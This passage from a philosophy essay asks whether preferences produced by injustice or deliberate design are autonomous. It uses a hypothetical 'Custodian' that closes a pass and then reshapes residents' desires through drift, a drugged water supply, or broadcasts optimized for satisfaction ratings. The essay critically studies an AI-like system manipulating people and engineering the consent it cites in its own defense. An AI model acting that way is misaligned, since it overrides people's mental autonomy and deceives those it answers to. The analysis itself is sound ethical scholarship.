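Enoch doesn't think that every preference with an injustice in its past is compromised. If a kidnapper locked him in a room with a piano for years and he came to love playing it, he thinks that love could be fully his own after his release, because the injustice of the kidnapping was incidental to the piano playing. He says that a preference is compromised only if it is sensitive to the injustice of the circumstances, and admits that he can't make this condition fully clear.

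The condition is hard to apply to custodian drift. The residents would have changed in the same way if a landslide had closed the pass, as in natural drift, so the injustice of the closure looks as incidental as the kidnapping. But Aesop's fox would also have lost interest in grapes that were merely too high, and Enoch counts the fox's preference as nonautonomous. One way to reconcile the two examples is to ask whether the preference concerns the thing that the injustice took away. The fox turned against the grapes stolen from him, whereas the prisoner came to like something that happened to be in the room. On this reading, custodian drift is like the fox's case, because the residents turned against the coast they had lost.

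Engineered desires raise a different difficulty. Enoch notes that, to avoid a circle, the injustice can't simply be the damage to autonomy that it is supposed to explain. The visitor in the valley committed a separate wrong by drugging people without their permission. But suppose he had instead sung a song that made everyone who heard it stop wanting to leave. He would have touched nobody and broken no ordinary rule. It is hard to explain why the song was unjust except by saying that it changed what people wanted without their consent. Enoch allows an earlier violation of autonomy to explain why a later preference lacks it, so he could say that the singer violated the residents' sovereignty over their own minds. That seems right, but it assumes that such influence is wrong instead of explaining why.

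The visitor's defender might also point out that the residents would have come to love the valley anyway. Enoch suggests that a preference may still be autonomous if an innocent cause operated alongside the injustice and would have been enough by itself. After the landslide, drift would have been an innocent cause, but the visitor acted before it could change the residents' preferences, so it never caused anything. The Custodian can't use this defense even in principle, since the drift it preempted would have resulted from its own closure of the pass.

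### What a compromised desire is worth

People usually have a reason not to interfere with one another's choices, even foolish ones, because people shape their own lives partly through those choices. Enoch argues that this reason weakens, and may disappear, when someone acts on a preference she has only because of injustice. He calls this conclusion dangerous. On his view, rescuers would have less reason to respect residents' wish to stay in the Custodian valleys than in a valley cut off by a landslide.

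This doesn't give the rescuers a reason to remove anyone by force. The residents are still responsible agents, and forcing them out would violate their sovereignty, however their desires were formed. It might also do more harm than good, and outsiders could easily mistake a sensible choice among bad options for a compromised preference. Enoch thinks the state's clearer duty is to prevent the injustice.

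The same reasoning weakens any permission that residents give the Custodian. Enoch imagines someone lying to the young composer about her prospects, so that she comes to prefer philosophy and lets another person take her musical instruments. Her permission may not have its usual force. If the residents voted in the tenth year to keep the pass closed, the Custodian could hardly treat the vote as approval of what it had done. Even a resident who knowingly picks the best of her remaining options hasn't agreed to having so few.

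The history of a desire may also affect how well a life goes. Theories that only add up satisfied desires ignore this history, but Enoch thinks an autonomous life is better, other things being equal, and that people gain none of this value by following preferences they have only because someone wronged them. On his view, the residents in custodian drift lack a value that their counterparts behind the landslide have, even though both groups spend their days the same way.

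### Pettigrew's counterexamples

In *When are choices, actions, and consent based on adaptive preferences nonautonomous?*, Pettigrew (2024) agrees with Enoch that a preference's content can't make it nonautonomous, but denies that unjust origins always do. He imagines a gay man in a severely homophobic society who likes to solve his own problems. The man can't stop police intimidation and street attacks alone, so he grudgingly joins a group of activists. Over the years, working with them becomes one of the things that give his life meaning. He would now choose to end the oppression with his allies even if he could do it alone. Oppression caused this preference, yet Pettigrew hesitates to call the man's choices nonautonomous.

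Enoch has a possible answer, because he thinks people can make a compromised preference their own. They may need to understand what was wrong with its origin and endorse it anyway, and their motives for endorsing it must not be compromised too. The activist knows exactly why he joined and has good reasons to value his friends. A resident who learned about the compound and still wanted to stay after a year's thought might also make the desire hers. She has a better chance in the departed engineer case, where nobody is still altering her mind. Under the Custodian, she would have to wonder whether it had also arranged her conclusion.

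Pettigrew's other example is harder to answer. In an imaginary society, people believe that men are naturally wise, so nobody criticizes or restrains boys. Girls get a good deal of freedom, but adults correct them when they are selfish, cruel or violent. The men grow up with rotten values and the women with sound ones. The society treats women unjustly by assuming that they lack moral sense, and this injustice shaped the women's preferences. Pettigrew is reluctant to say that those preferences lack any autonomy.

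This conflicts with Enoch's judgment that unjustly improving people's desires leaves them with a deficit. Both judgments are plausible, perhaps because people imagine different methods. Correcting a child usually involves telling her what she did and why it was wrong, so she can see the reasons for herself, whereas people think of threats or drugs when they read a phrase like "unjust means". If this explains why the judgments differ, the method matters at least as much as the injustice, and custodian drift and custodian engineering may differ more than Enoch's criterion implies.

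Pettigrew also thinks the criterion may be circular. He imagines a society designed to give people exactly the preferences it will then satisfy. Women grow up moderately altruistic and take caring roles, while men grow up moderately self-centered and take roles that reward ambition. Everyone gets what they want, and none of the preferences is irrational. Whether the society is oppressive depends partly on whether these preferences are compromised, but according to Enoch, that depends on whether the society is oppressive. Pettigrew thinks the question of whether it is oppressive might have no answer, rather than one that is hard to discover.

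A Custodian could build such a system. In the valley, however, the circularity can be avoided. On the day the pass closed, the Custodian stopped residents who wanted to leave and whose desires nobody had yet altered. That was unjust, whatever anyone came to want later. If the Custodian conditioned their grandchildren from birth, there would be no comparable day before the grandchildren's desires were altered.

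### Asking first

People sometimes have good reason to let someone else change what they want. In the case of the invited visitor, a resident knowingly asks the visitor for his compound after the landslide. Her new desire would pass both Frankfurt's and Christman's tests, because she wanted to have it and accepts where it came from. Nobody kept anything from her or treated her unjustly. The desire is at least as much hers as one that had developed over ten years without her noticing.

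If the Custodian closed the pass and then offered her the same compound, her choice to take it could still be her own. Enoch holds that people who pick the best of a bad set of options can be acting autonomously. But she needed relief because the Custodian had closed the pass, so an injustice still helped cause her love of the valley. Her consent excuses the Custodian for giving her the compound, but not for closing the pass.

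Consent to a future desire is also hard to withdraw. A patient can usually change her mind about a treatment, but a resident who has come to love the valley no longer has a motive to change hers. Enoch discusses people who deliberately arrange to lose their autonomy later. He thinks their later selves are not fully autonomous despite that choice, though he finds such cases complicated. One precaution would be a compound that wore off every year, so that the resident could decide again with her old desire back. She might find the weeks without it miserable, and a kind engineer would be tempted to skip them.

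Franklin and colleagues describe two kinds of preference that a system could consult before changing anyone's preferences. A meta-preference is a preference about which preferences to have. Someone may enjoy a film and wish that she didn't, or dislike mushrooms and wish that she liked them. A preference-change preference is about how one's preferences are changed. A person might be happy for friends to win her over to mushrooms by cooking them well but object to being hypnotized into liking them.

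Ashton and Franklin apply this to recommender systems, the software that chooses what people see online. They criticize proposals to prevent or penalize changes in users' preferences, because some users welcome the changes. If a system could predict how a recommendation would affect someone, it could ask her first, much as film ratings warn viewers about content. It could also show her the preferences it has inferred and let her correct them.

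They see a gap in their own proposal. A system could first change a person's meta-preferences and then, with her approval, change her other preferences. They don't know how easy this would be, but they think meta-preferences are more stable than ordinary ones. A chronic illness may change whether someone cares about being healthy, but a nearby burger restaurant won't. This stability might protect people from a recommender system, but it offers little protection from a Custodian, which could use the same trick as the engineer who gave the homebody her pride.

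The Custodian could instead follow the preferences people had before it influenced them. This would stop it from creating the gap, but, like the initial reward objective, it could lock in desires that people would have outgrown. It would also require the Custodian to do more than leave minds alone. If some residents said in the first week that they never wanted to forget the sea, the Custodian would have to counteract drift to respect that wish, perhaps by including ships in the evening broadcasts.

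### People who never wanted anything else

If the Custodian designed new people to love the valley, it couldn't ask their permission first, because they wouldn't exist yet. It would override no earlier desire, and they would have no former self to compare themselves with. Philosophers have debated a closely related case, in which people build artificial minds that matter morally and want to serve.

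In 2007 and 2011, the philosopher Steve Petersen defended creating servants that are designed to want to serve. Bales (2024) replies to him in *Against Willing Servitude*, using a version of the case that removes the obvious objections. He imagines AIs that are about as intelligent as humans, enjoy serving, never have to do anything immoral, and could leave at any time. They come into existence wanting only to serve. Bales argues that making them would still impair their autonomy.

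Bales has two main reasons. The first is that an AI servant's desires are derivative. It wants to vacuum because a human wants a clean floor, and to cook because a human wants dinner, so it governs itself only by checking what someone else wants. Bales compares the servant to the philosopher Thomas Hill's example of a deferential wife, who buys the clothes her husband prefers and invites the guests he wants to see. She doesn't respond properly to her own worth, and an AI with no independent desires at all would be worse off in this respect.

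His other reason concerns how the servant was created. The philosopher Alfred Mele imagined two graduate students, Ann, who is industrious, and Beth, who isn't but is thriving. Their dean has Beth hypnotized until her mind matches Ann's in the relevant respects. Ann seems autonomous and Beth doesn't, so the history of a person's desires must matter. A newly created mind has no earlier character to override, and on Mele's account its autonomy depends partly on whether it could ever shed the desires it starts with. Humans may be born with some they can't shed, such as the desire for food, but they also acquire many others that they can examine and drop, which Bales's servants do not. Bales puts more weight on respect, and thinks that people who create a mind as a tool for their own wishes disrespect its agency.

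Much of this doesn't apply to a child whom the Custodian designs to love the valley. Her love of it needn't derive from anyone else's wishes, and she may also want to learn the violin or quarrel with her brother. On Mele's account, her love of the valley may not be autonomous if she could never shed it, but the rest of her mental life could be. The Deltas in *Brave New World*, whom Bales uses as an example, are closer to his servants because the state shapes their whole lives around work for the higher castes.

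Bales's point about creation applies to her more directly. He thinks a person's autonomy suffers if she has her desires because they serve her creator, whatever those desires are. He suspects her autonomy can survive if the creator chose her goals for the sake of her own flourishing and left her plenty of freedom to decide how to pursue it. Two children with the same love of the valley could then differ in autonomy because they were designed for different reasons.

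Petersen's defense includes a comparison with labradors, which people have bred to enjoy fetching. Few people think breeding them is wrong. Bales replies that a labrador has many desires unrelated to its owner, and often wants to fetch long after its owner has had enough. A labrador also lacks the kind of agency that would make a life of service degrading.

A stronger defense is that the servants lose nothing, since otherwise they would never have existed. Bales answers that an act can be wrong without leaving anyone worse off. The philosopher Gregory Kavka imagined a couple who have a child in order to sell it into slavery. Most people would condemn them even if the child's life was better than no life. Bales thinks this is because creating someone without one of the central goods of life can wrong her, and he counts autonomy among those goods. He admits that he may be wrong, as Petersen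 did when defending the opposite view. In particular, Bales worries that autonomy may matter only because of something peculiar to human psychology or culture.

*Should the State Prohibit the Production of Artificial Persons?* lists objections that don't rest on autonomy, including the loss of a chance to fulfill one's potential, which Petersen disputes, and Bartek Chomanski's charge that the programmers show the vice of manipulativeness. The paper also argues that the wrongness of building such servants isn't enough to make it a crime.

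Schwitzgebel and Garza, in *Designing AI with Rights, Consciousness, Self-Respect, and Freedom*, worry especially about AIs designed to want to sacrifice themselves cheerfully for their creators. They would give these AIs the freedom to explore values other than the ones their designers chose. A Custodian could follow this advice for children born in the valley by teaching them about the coast and encouraging them to question their attachment to home. But if a child concluded that she would rather live by the sea, the pass would still be closed.

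## Whether deliberate design adds a wrong

Custodian engineering differs from custodian drift in both aim and method. The Custodian intends the residents to have the new desire, and it acts on their minds to produce it. Someone who finds engineering worse could be objecting to the aim, the method or both, so it helps to have cases in which only one is present.

In *strategic drift*, the Custodian closes the pass so that the residents will stop wanting the coast. It knows how people adapt to a closed option, so it waits. It never tampers with their water or broadcasts.

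In *foreseen drift*, the Custodian closes the pass to protect its machinery. It predicts that the residents will lose interest in the coast within ten years, but it gains nothing from their loss of interest. It could slow the change by showing them films of the sea, but it doesn't.

The *optimizer* is the Custodian that kept the evening broadcasts with the best satisfaction ratings, until none of them showed ships. It influences people's minds every night without trying to change any particular desire.

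| Case | Does the Custodian aim at the new desire? | Does it know the desire will change? | What changes the desire |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foreseen drift | No | Yes | The closed pass |
| Strategic drift | Yes | Yes | The closed pass |
| The optimizer | No | Not at first | Broadcasts |
| Custodian engineering | Yes | Yes | A compound |

Whether the optimizer has an aim depends on what counts as an aim in a machine. Franklin, Tomei and Gorman (2023), in *Strengthening the EU AI Act*, use a test based only on behavior. A system aims at an outcome if it could have acted otherwise, can recognize the outcome, predicts that its action will lead there, and benefits from the result. The optimizer meets all four conditions when the outcome is high ratings. It also benefits when residents forget the coast, because they then give higher ratings, but it neither measures nor predicts the forgetting. By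 this test, it aims at high ratings but not at the forgetting. That might change if someone added a survey question about the coast to its data, even if the broadcasts stayed the same.

### Whether the aim matters by itself

According to the doctrine of double effect, an intended harm is harder to justify than a merely foreseen one, so strategic drift would be harder to justify than foreseen drift. The philosopher T. M. Scanlon rejects the doctrine, arguing that an agent's intentions usually bear on how well the agent reasoned, not on whether the act was permissible. The residents' experience seems to support him, since they live through the same ten years in both valleys.

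But an aim also affects what the Custodian would do if the drift stalled. Suppose one resident keeps painting the sea and hanging the pictures in the village hall. In strategic drift, she is an obstacle to the Custodian's aim, which gives it a reason to take the pictures down that it would not have in foreseen drift.

The Custodian's aim might also affect how free the residents are. Theories of freedom usually leave people's desires out of the definition, to avoid Berlin's problem of the prisoner who loves his cell. In 2007 the political theorists Keith Dowding and Martin van Hees argued that leaving desires out entirely also has counterintuitive results. They suggested that a theory might avoid these by describing a constraint partly in terms of what the person imposing it intends. Two valleys with the same closed pass could then contain different kinds of unfreedom if the Custodian closed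 one to keep people away from its machinery and the other to keep them from the life they want.

One problem with the suggestion is that a resident would have to know the Custodian's motives to know how unfree she was. It also doesn't cover the case of the departed engineer, who constrained no one.

### Manipulation

The ordinary word for what the visitor did to the residents' minds is manipulation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) quotes the philosopher Joseph Raz, who wrote that manipulation "does not interfere with a person's options" but perverts how she reaches decisions, forms preferences or adopts goals. This fits the visitor, who left the residents' options as the landslide had left them. Manipulation doesn't require lasting power over the victim. Iago manipulates Othello, his commanding officer, and teenagers nag parents who control their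 allowance.

It is less clear what makes an influence manipulative. Robert Noggle's "Mistake Account", published in 2025, treats manipulation as influence that works by inducing a mistake. The mistake may be a faulty mental state, such as a false belief or undeserved guilt, or a choice against the person's own better judgment. In 1996 Noggle had defined manipulation as an *attempt* to make someone's beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of the ideals that apply to them. The newer definition depends on how the influence works, so an influence might meet it even if no one intended a mistake.

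If manipulation requires leading someone into a mistake, a drug that changes the preferences of several thousand residents might not be manipulative at all. The residents may not be making a mistake, since they believe nothing false about the coast, the valley is a good place to live, and loving it may be perfectly fitting. Drift does worse by this standard, because it leaves some residents falsely convinced that nobody could be happy by the sea.

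Massimo Renzo's account offers a way to avoid this problem. He thinks manipulators intentionally interfere with people's efforts to respond to their reasons, and that someone can fall short by doing the right thing for the wrong reason. Suppose a blight kills the valley's orchards and half of a resident's friends move to the far end. Someone who had come to love the valley for its orchards and company would love it less. If the compound keeps the resident's devotion just as strong, her desire isn't a response to the valley's merits, even if it once happened to match them. A more sophisticated compound could produce a desire that did respond to such changes, and Renzo's objection to the result would then be weaker.

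On Michael Klenk's account, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains it, a manipulator influences people while disregarding whether the method reveals reasons to them. The manipulator doesn't have to cause a mistake or intend to cause one. Cardiff University's *Rethinking Manipulation* adds that the influence must not be accidental, but that serving a function is enough to meet this condition. A website's design can meet it even if no individual or group intended its effects on users.

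On Klenk's view, the optimizer is manipulative. It selects broadcasts because they raise ratings, without checking whether they give residents a reason to prefer the valley. Strategic drift seems to be manipulative too, since the Custodian uses the closed pass to change people's desires, and a closed pass gives them no information about the coast. Foreseen drift isn't manipulative, because the Custodian closes the pass only to protect machinery.

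A definition this broad also covers much harmless behavior, such as dressing up for an interview or telling jokes to put shy guests at ease. Shlomo Cohen counts much of such behavior as manipulation and concludes that manipulation isn't even typically bad. If he is right, calling the compound manipulative isn't enough to show that the visitor did wrong.

Cohen's own account still separates the interview suit from the compound. He lists features that make an influence more like operating a machine, including getting inside the target's head, exploiting her vulnerabilities, hiding what is going on, and departing from what she would expect. The compound has nearly all of these features, while the suit has few. Good intentions don't remove the objection, because people still argue about whether well-meant nudges are wrongfully manipulative even when they agree that the nudges do good.

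The usual explanation of why manipulation is wrong, that it undermines autonomy, looks incomplete given a case in the encyclopedia. Tonya has decided for herself to leave an abusive partner, and when she is tempted to go back, Irving manipulates her into keeping to her decision. He supports her autonomy overall, and most of us would forgive him, but it would still have been better to find another way. Any complaint she has would be about how he treated her rather than what she lost.

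### A right to mental integrity

Some legal scholars would describe that complaint as the violation of a right. Douglas and Forsberg (2021) define a right to mental integrity as a right against certain kinds of nonconsensual interference with the mind, and model it on the right to bodily integrity that underlies the requirement of consent to medical treatment. They trace recent interest in this right to Jan Christoph Bublitz and Reinhard Merkel, who proposed in 2014 that the law recognize a right to mental self-determination, including freedom from "mental manipulations".

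The analogy with the body explains wrongs that harm can't. A surgeon who removes a harmless mole from an unconscious patient without prior consent wrongs the patient, even if the patient likes the result. If the surgeon operates on the wrong patient by mistake, he infringes the same right unintentionally. An optimizer could therefore infringe people's mental integrity without intending to, though we would blame it less, or blame its designers.

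The right to bodily integrity already covers a drug in the water, but minds need a right of their own if the visitor could get the same result with a song or a broadcast, which enters nobody's body. Ligthart, Dore-Horgan and Meynen (2025), in *The Right to Personal Integrity*, note that criminal justice long operated through the body, with punishments such as quartering and instruments such as the rack. When rulers had only such tools, safeguarding the body gave people a good deal of protection.

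It is hard to say where the right ends. Friends, preachers and novelists change people's minds without permission, and nobody thinks they should need it. *Critical Reflections on the Need for a Right to Mental Self-Determination* quotes a later definition by Bublitz that includes "claims against others to not-interfere with minds", which, read literally, would cover all of them. Bublitz and Merkel narrow the right by distinguishing direct interventions, such as drugs and brain stimulation, from influences that people perceive and can respond to, and they protect people more strictly against direct interventions.

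That line is rough but usable. Under it, nobody may use the compound on people without their consent, but anybody may give an honest lecture on the merits of valley life. The broadcasts are harder to classify, because residents perceive the programs but can't notice the missing ships. The right to mental integrity doesn't cover strategic drift, because the Custodian acted only on the pass. If strategic drift is worse than foreseen drift, it must be for some other reason.

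A critic might add that appealing to the right only names the wrong and doesn't explain it. This is partly fair, but we usually accept that it was the patient's body as enough explanation of why the surgeon should have asked about the mole.

### What European law prohibits

Since February 2025, the European Union's AI Act has banned some AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. The ban applies only if the technique has the objective or effect of materially distorting people's behavior by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. The technique must also lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have taken, in a way that causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm.

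Custodian engineering might escape this ban. The pass is closed, so the residents stay in the valley both before and after the installation, and at first the compound causes no decision they wouldn't otherwise have made. If they are no worse off, it also causes no significant harm.

Franklin and colleagues noticed the first of these gaps in the June 2023 draft, which also concerned behavior. They pointed out that a system could distort someone's preferences now and harmfully change her behavior much later, and they proposed that the law expressly protect preferences as well. The final text still refers to behavior. In the valley, the delayed effect would appear if the pass reopened in the tenth year and the residents turned down a journey they had once longed to make.

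Adding preferences would not close the other gap. As long as the ban requires significant harm, it can't cover a wrong that leaves people as well off as before. A right to mental integrity could cover such a wrong, which is a reason to want the right as well as the ban.

### Using the residents' own wills

A guard at the pass can stop a resident from leaving but can't make her want to stay. Once the Custodian has installed that desire, it no longer needs the guard, because she will stay without him and discourage others from leaving. If her son talks about leaving for the sea, she will talk him out of it, sincerely and with a mother's authority, helping to carry out the Custodian's plan while believing it is her own.

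Cohen thinks that seeing an influence as manipulation means seeing it through a metaphor he calls "mechanification", in which one person operates another like a mechanism. Renzo says that manipulators exploit people's capacity to act for reasons, rather than just bypassing it. A locked gate doesn't exploit that capacity, and a threat doesn't quite do so either, because someone who gives in to a threat knows whose purpose she is serving and can resent it.

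People use one another's wills all the time. A baker who cuts his prices in the evening wants customers to want his bread, but he gives them a reason, and his plan fails if they don't find the reason good enough. The compound can work without satisfying anyone's judgment.

This complaint is harder to make against the departed engineer, because he wanted nothing from the residents. If the wrong is treating people merely as means, he seems innocent of it, since their happiness was his goal.

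The visitor still decided what the residents' goal would be. Immanuel Kant held that other people can force someone to act but can never force her to have an end, because only she can make something her end. The compound looks like a counterexample. A Kantian could reply that it gave the residents a strong urge, which becomes their end only when they take it up themselves. On either view, the visitor did something that was for the residents to do. This objection is more about usurping their wills than about using them, and it applies to both the visitor and the Custodian.

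The complaint about usurpation fits strategic drift less well, because the residents do the adapting themselves. The complaint about use fits it exactly, because the Custodian relies on the residents' need to stop longing for what they can't have, much as a con artist relies on his victim's wish to be rich.

### Consent that the Custodian produced

In the first week, a resident's grievance is simple. She wanted to go to the coast, and the Custodian stopped her. After the installation, she no longer cares to press the grievance. If an outsider asks how the Custodian has treated the valley, everyone says they are happy to be there, and the Custodian can cite their answers in its defense.

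The philosopher Bernard Williams proposed a principle that rules out this defense. He argued that people's acceptance of a justification for power doesn't count if that power produced the acceptance. Medical ethicists apply a similar idea to single decisions when they require that nobody manipulate a patient into consenting.

The principle only discounts the consent. It doesn't yet explain why producing the consent is a further wrong. Producing it may be like a defendant hypnotizing the only witness, which is a wrong beyond the original crime even if the jury would have acquitted him anyway. The people in the valley are in the position of that witness, but they are also the victims.

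The natural objection is that drift silences people too. By the tenth year of foreseen drift, nobody complains. Under Williams's principle, at least on a broad reading, the Custodian cannot cite that silence in its defense either, because its power brought the silence about. But in foreseen drift the silence is one more consequence of closing the pass, and it makes the closure worse. In Custodian engineering, the Custodian commits a second act to remove a grievance it already had to answer. In strategic drift, the closure is also meant to remove the grievance it creates.

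Another objection is that a grievance can exist even if no one feels it. A burglar who robs a man in a coma has still wronged him. Outsiders could press the residents' case, using the diaries the residents kept in the first week. This would preserve an accurate record, but the grievance belongs to the residents, who are entitled to press it, drop it or forgive. A resident who sees nothing to forgive can't forgive the Custodian, and an outsider who pressed the grievance against her wishes would be deciding for her, as the Custodian did.

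How much the residents lose depends on how much the engineer changes. Someone who loves the valley can still condemn the closure on principle, or for the sake of a cousin who dreamed of being a sailor. She can also resent the compound. The Custodian could remove every objection only by altering her sense of fairness and her dislike of tampering as well. In the departed engineer case, nobody is responsible for the landslide, so the residents' contentment could excuse only the visitor's own act, which they can still resent.

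This wrong is therefore most serious when the engineer is also a ruler with something to answer for. It goes beyond the republican objection about control, since the residents had almost no control to lose. For people who can't remove or resist their ruler, disagreement may be the only thing the ruler doesn't yet decide. A prisoner with no hope of appeal can still refuse to say that his sentence was just, and that refusal matters to him even though it changes nothing.

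The table sets these complaints against the cases.

| Complaint | Custodian engineering | Strategic drift | Foreseen drift | The optimizer | The departed engineer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manipulation, on Klenk's view | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Violation of mental integrity | Yes | No | No | Possibly | Yes |
| Use or usurpation of people's wills | Yes | Use only | No | No | Usurpation only |
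| Producing the consent that excuses one | Yes | Yes | Only if the Custodian cites it | Only if the Custodian cites it | Only for his own act |

### Planned causes and blind ones

All these complaints depend on a planner making a difference. A skeptic can reply that every desire has causes outside the person who has it. Residents in natural drift chose neither the landslide nor the psychology that reconciled them to it. If their love of the valley is acceptable, why should it matter to the people in the next valley that somebody planned their love for it?

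Philosophers of free will have worked out arguments of this shape in detail. Derk Pereboom imagines that Professor Plum murders a woman for selfish reasons, and varies the reason he became so selfish:

1. Neuroscientists directly produce his states of mind.
2. They programmed him at the start of his life to reason selfishly.
3. His community trained him to reason that way.
4. Ordinary causes determined his character, and nobody planned it.

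Pereboom argues that Plum isn't responsible in the first case and that no difference between one case and the next is big enough to make him responsible, so he isn't responsible in the last case either. Alfred Mele offers a shorter version. A goddess, Diana, creates a fertilized egg with exactly the makeup that will lead the man it becomes, Ernie, to perform a certain act thirty years later. Another man might grow from an identical egg in a world that differs only in having no Diana. It is hard to see how her plan could make Ernie less free than his double.

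Both arguments concern responsibility, but the skeptic can adapt them. Suppose that a landslide closes the pass and also breaks open a mineral spring, which by chance carries the visitor's compound into the wells. Within a week, everyone loves the valley. The residents have the same desire as in the departed engineer's case, caused by the same chemical, but nobody intended it. Pereboom similarly replaces the neuroscientists with a machine that formed by accident, and says that Plum still isn't responsible.

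The spring does seem to show that the designer isn't what makes the desire foreign. If the visitor's compound gave people a desire that isn't fully theirs, so did the spring, which nobody designed. The desire is more likely foreign because the chemical bypassed their judgment.

It shows much less about whether anyone wronged them. Throwing a branch at someone is wrong even if a falling branch could have left the same bruise. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the point with a crowded subway car, in which passengers are bound to bump into one another. Jones uses the crowding to bump a rival for a job out of the door just as it closes. Some bumping was inevitable, but that doesn't excuse his. Similarly, the residents were always going to be subject to influences they didn't choose, but that doesn't permit the visitor or the Custodian to add another.

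So a planned cause may wrong the victim even if it makes her life go no worse than an unplanned one would. Arguments like Pereboom's can also run in the other direction. Michael McKenna starts from the ordinary case, in which Plum seems responsible, and works back toward the case with the neuroscientists. Someone who was sure that engineering is objectionable could instead start from the engineered case and conclude that ordinary upbringing deserves more suspicion than it gets.

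### What people judge about planned influence

Psychologists have tested whether a planner affects how ordinary people assign blame. In *Manipulating morality* (2015), Phillips and Shaw gave 78 Americans a story about a government that destroys farm machinery and food stores. Hungry industrial workers then raid a village and kill people. Half the participants read that the government had caused the shortage by accident, and half read that it had wanted the workers to attack. The workers knew nothing of the plan, but participants blamed them less when the government had intended the attack (4.35 against 5.32, where higher numbers mean more blame).

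This comes close to comparing strategic drift with an accident, because the government changed the workers' circumstances rather than their brains. A further study with 334 people used a subtler contrast, in which the government always intended an attack on one village and the workers attacked either that village or another. Participants blamed the workers slightly less when they attacked the intended village (3.89 against 4.27), but blamed the government equally in both versions.

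In the last study, Phillips and Shaw asked some of the 300 participants how much the situation had caused the workers, or their counterparts in other stories, to act. The answers didn't depend on whether anyone had planned the situation. Other participants rated how much the government, or its counterpart, had *made* these people act, and those ratings rose from 3.51 to 5.27 when there was a plan. People seem to see a planner as controlling someone from a distance, even when the pressure on that person is the same.

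Murray and Lombrozo (2017), in *Effects of Manipulation on Attributions of Causation, Free Will, and Moral Responsibility*, separated the planner's aim from his method. In one of their six stories, a tourist drops a nut from a skyscraper into a businessman's coffee. The businessman jumps up and knocks over the table, killing another man. The researchers ran seven experiments with 480 participants each, adding one feature at a time to the tourist's state of mind or method. The table gives average ratings, from 1 to 7, of the responsibility of the second person, such as the businessman, across all six stories, in the versions where he acted most deliberately.

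| Feature added to the first person's act | Rating without it | Rating with it |
|---|---|---|
| Foreseeing what the second person would do | 3.92 | 4.20 |
| Intending it | 5.83 | 5.47 |
| Intending the death as well | 5.44 | 4.87 |
| Using mind control, such as a drug in the coffee, instead of changing the surroundings | 5.42 | 3.63 |

Foresight made no statistically significant difference. Intending the death lowered the ratings a little, and going around the second person's judgment lowered them about three times as much. The first row starts lower because in that experiment the second person never intended to kill anyone.

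These results suggest that people would see custodian engineering in the valley as very different from strategic drift, and strategic drift as only somewhat different from foreseen drift. Murray and Lombrozo also use the results against arguments like Pereboom's. People think manipulation clearly undermines responsibility only when it bypasses the person's mind, which ordinary causes don't do.

Their experiments didn't include a blind cause that bypasses the mind, as the mineral spring does. A 2013 study by Adam Feltz, which they describe, came closer by replacing the manipulator in versions of Pereboom's cases with a brain tumor. The tumor reduced people's judgments of responsibility significantly less than an intentional agent did. So people seem to respond to the presence of a plan as well as to the method, even when the cause works directly on the brain.

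None of these studies asked participants whether the manipulated person had been wronged. They asked how responsible he was for someone else's death, which bears more directly on whether the act was fully his. Taylor and Maranges (2020), in *Are the folk historicists about moral responsibility?*, also asked about responsibility and found that a substantial number of people withhold it from agents who were manipulated in the past. To test the complaint itself, researchers would have to ask participants whether the workers could justly resent the government for using them, or present the valley cases directly.

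Even clear answers would need interpreting. Cushman and Young (2011) proposed that people judge acts more harshly than omissions, and intended harms more harshly than side effects, because they first attribute cause and intention differently in these cases. Someone who condemns strategic drift more than foreseen drift may therefore see the Custodian as more of a cause, without holding any principle about aims. Kupfer and colleagues (2026), in *Mental states*, find that the weight people give to intentions varies with culture, the kind of offense and their relationship to the offender. People excuse a relative's accident more readily than a stranger's. Residents who had come to think of the Custodian as a parent might judge it more gently than we would, and the Custodian could encourage them to.

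An intuition is better evidence if it tracks a difference that we can defend on other grounds. Murray and Lombrozo suggest that people are responding to how robust the causal connection is. If a mineral spring had no effect on the woman who paints the sea, she would go on wanting the coast, whereas a planner whose first method failed would notice and try another. A planned influence therefore leaves less room for a person's own character to affect the outcome, and she could reasonably object to that. This matters most when the planner can keep trying, as the Custodian can and the dead visitor can't.
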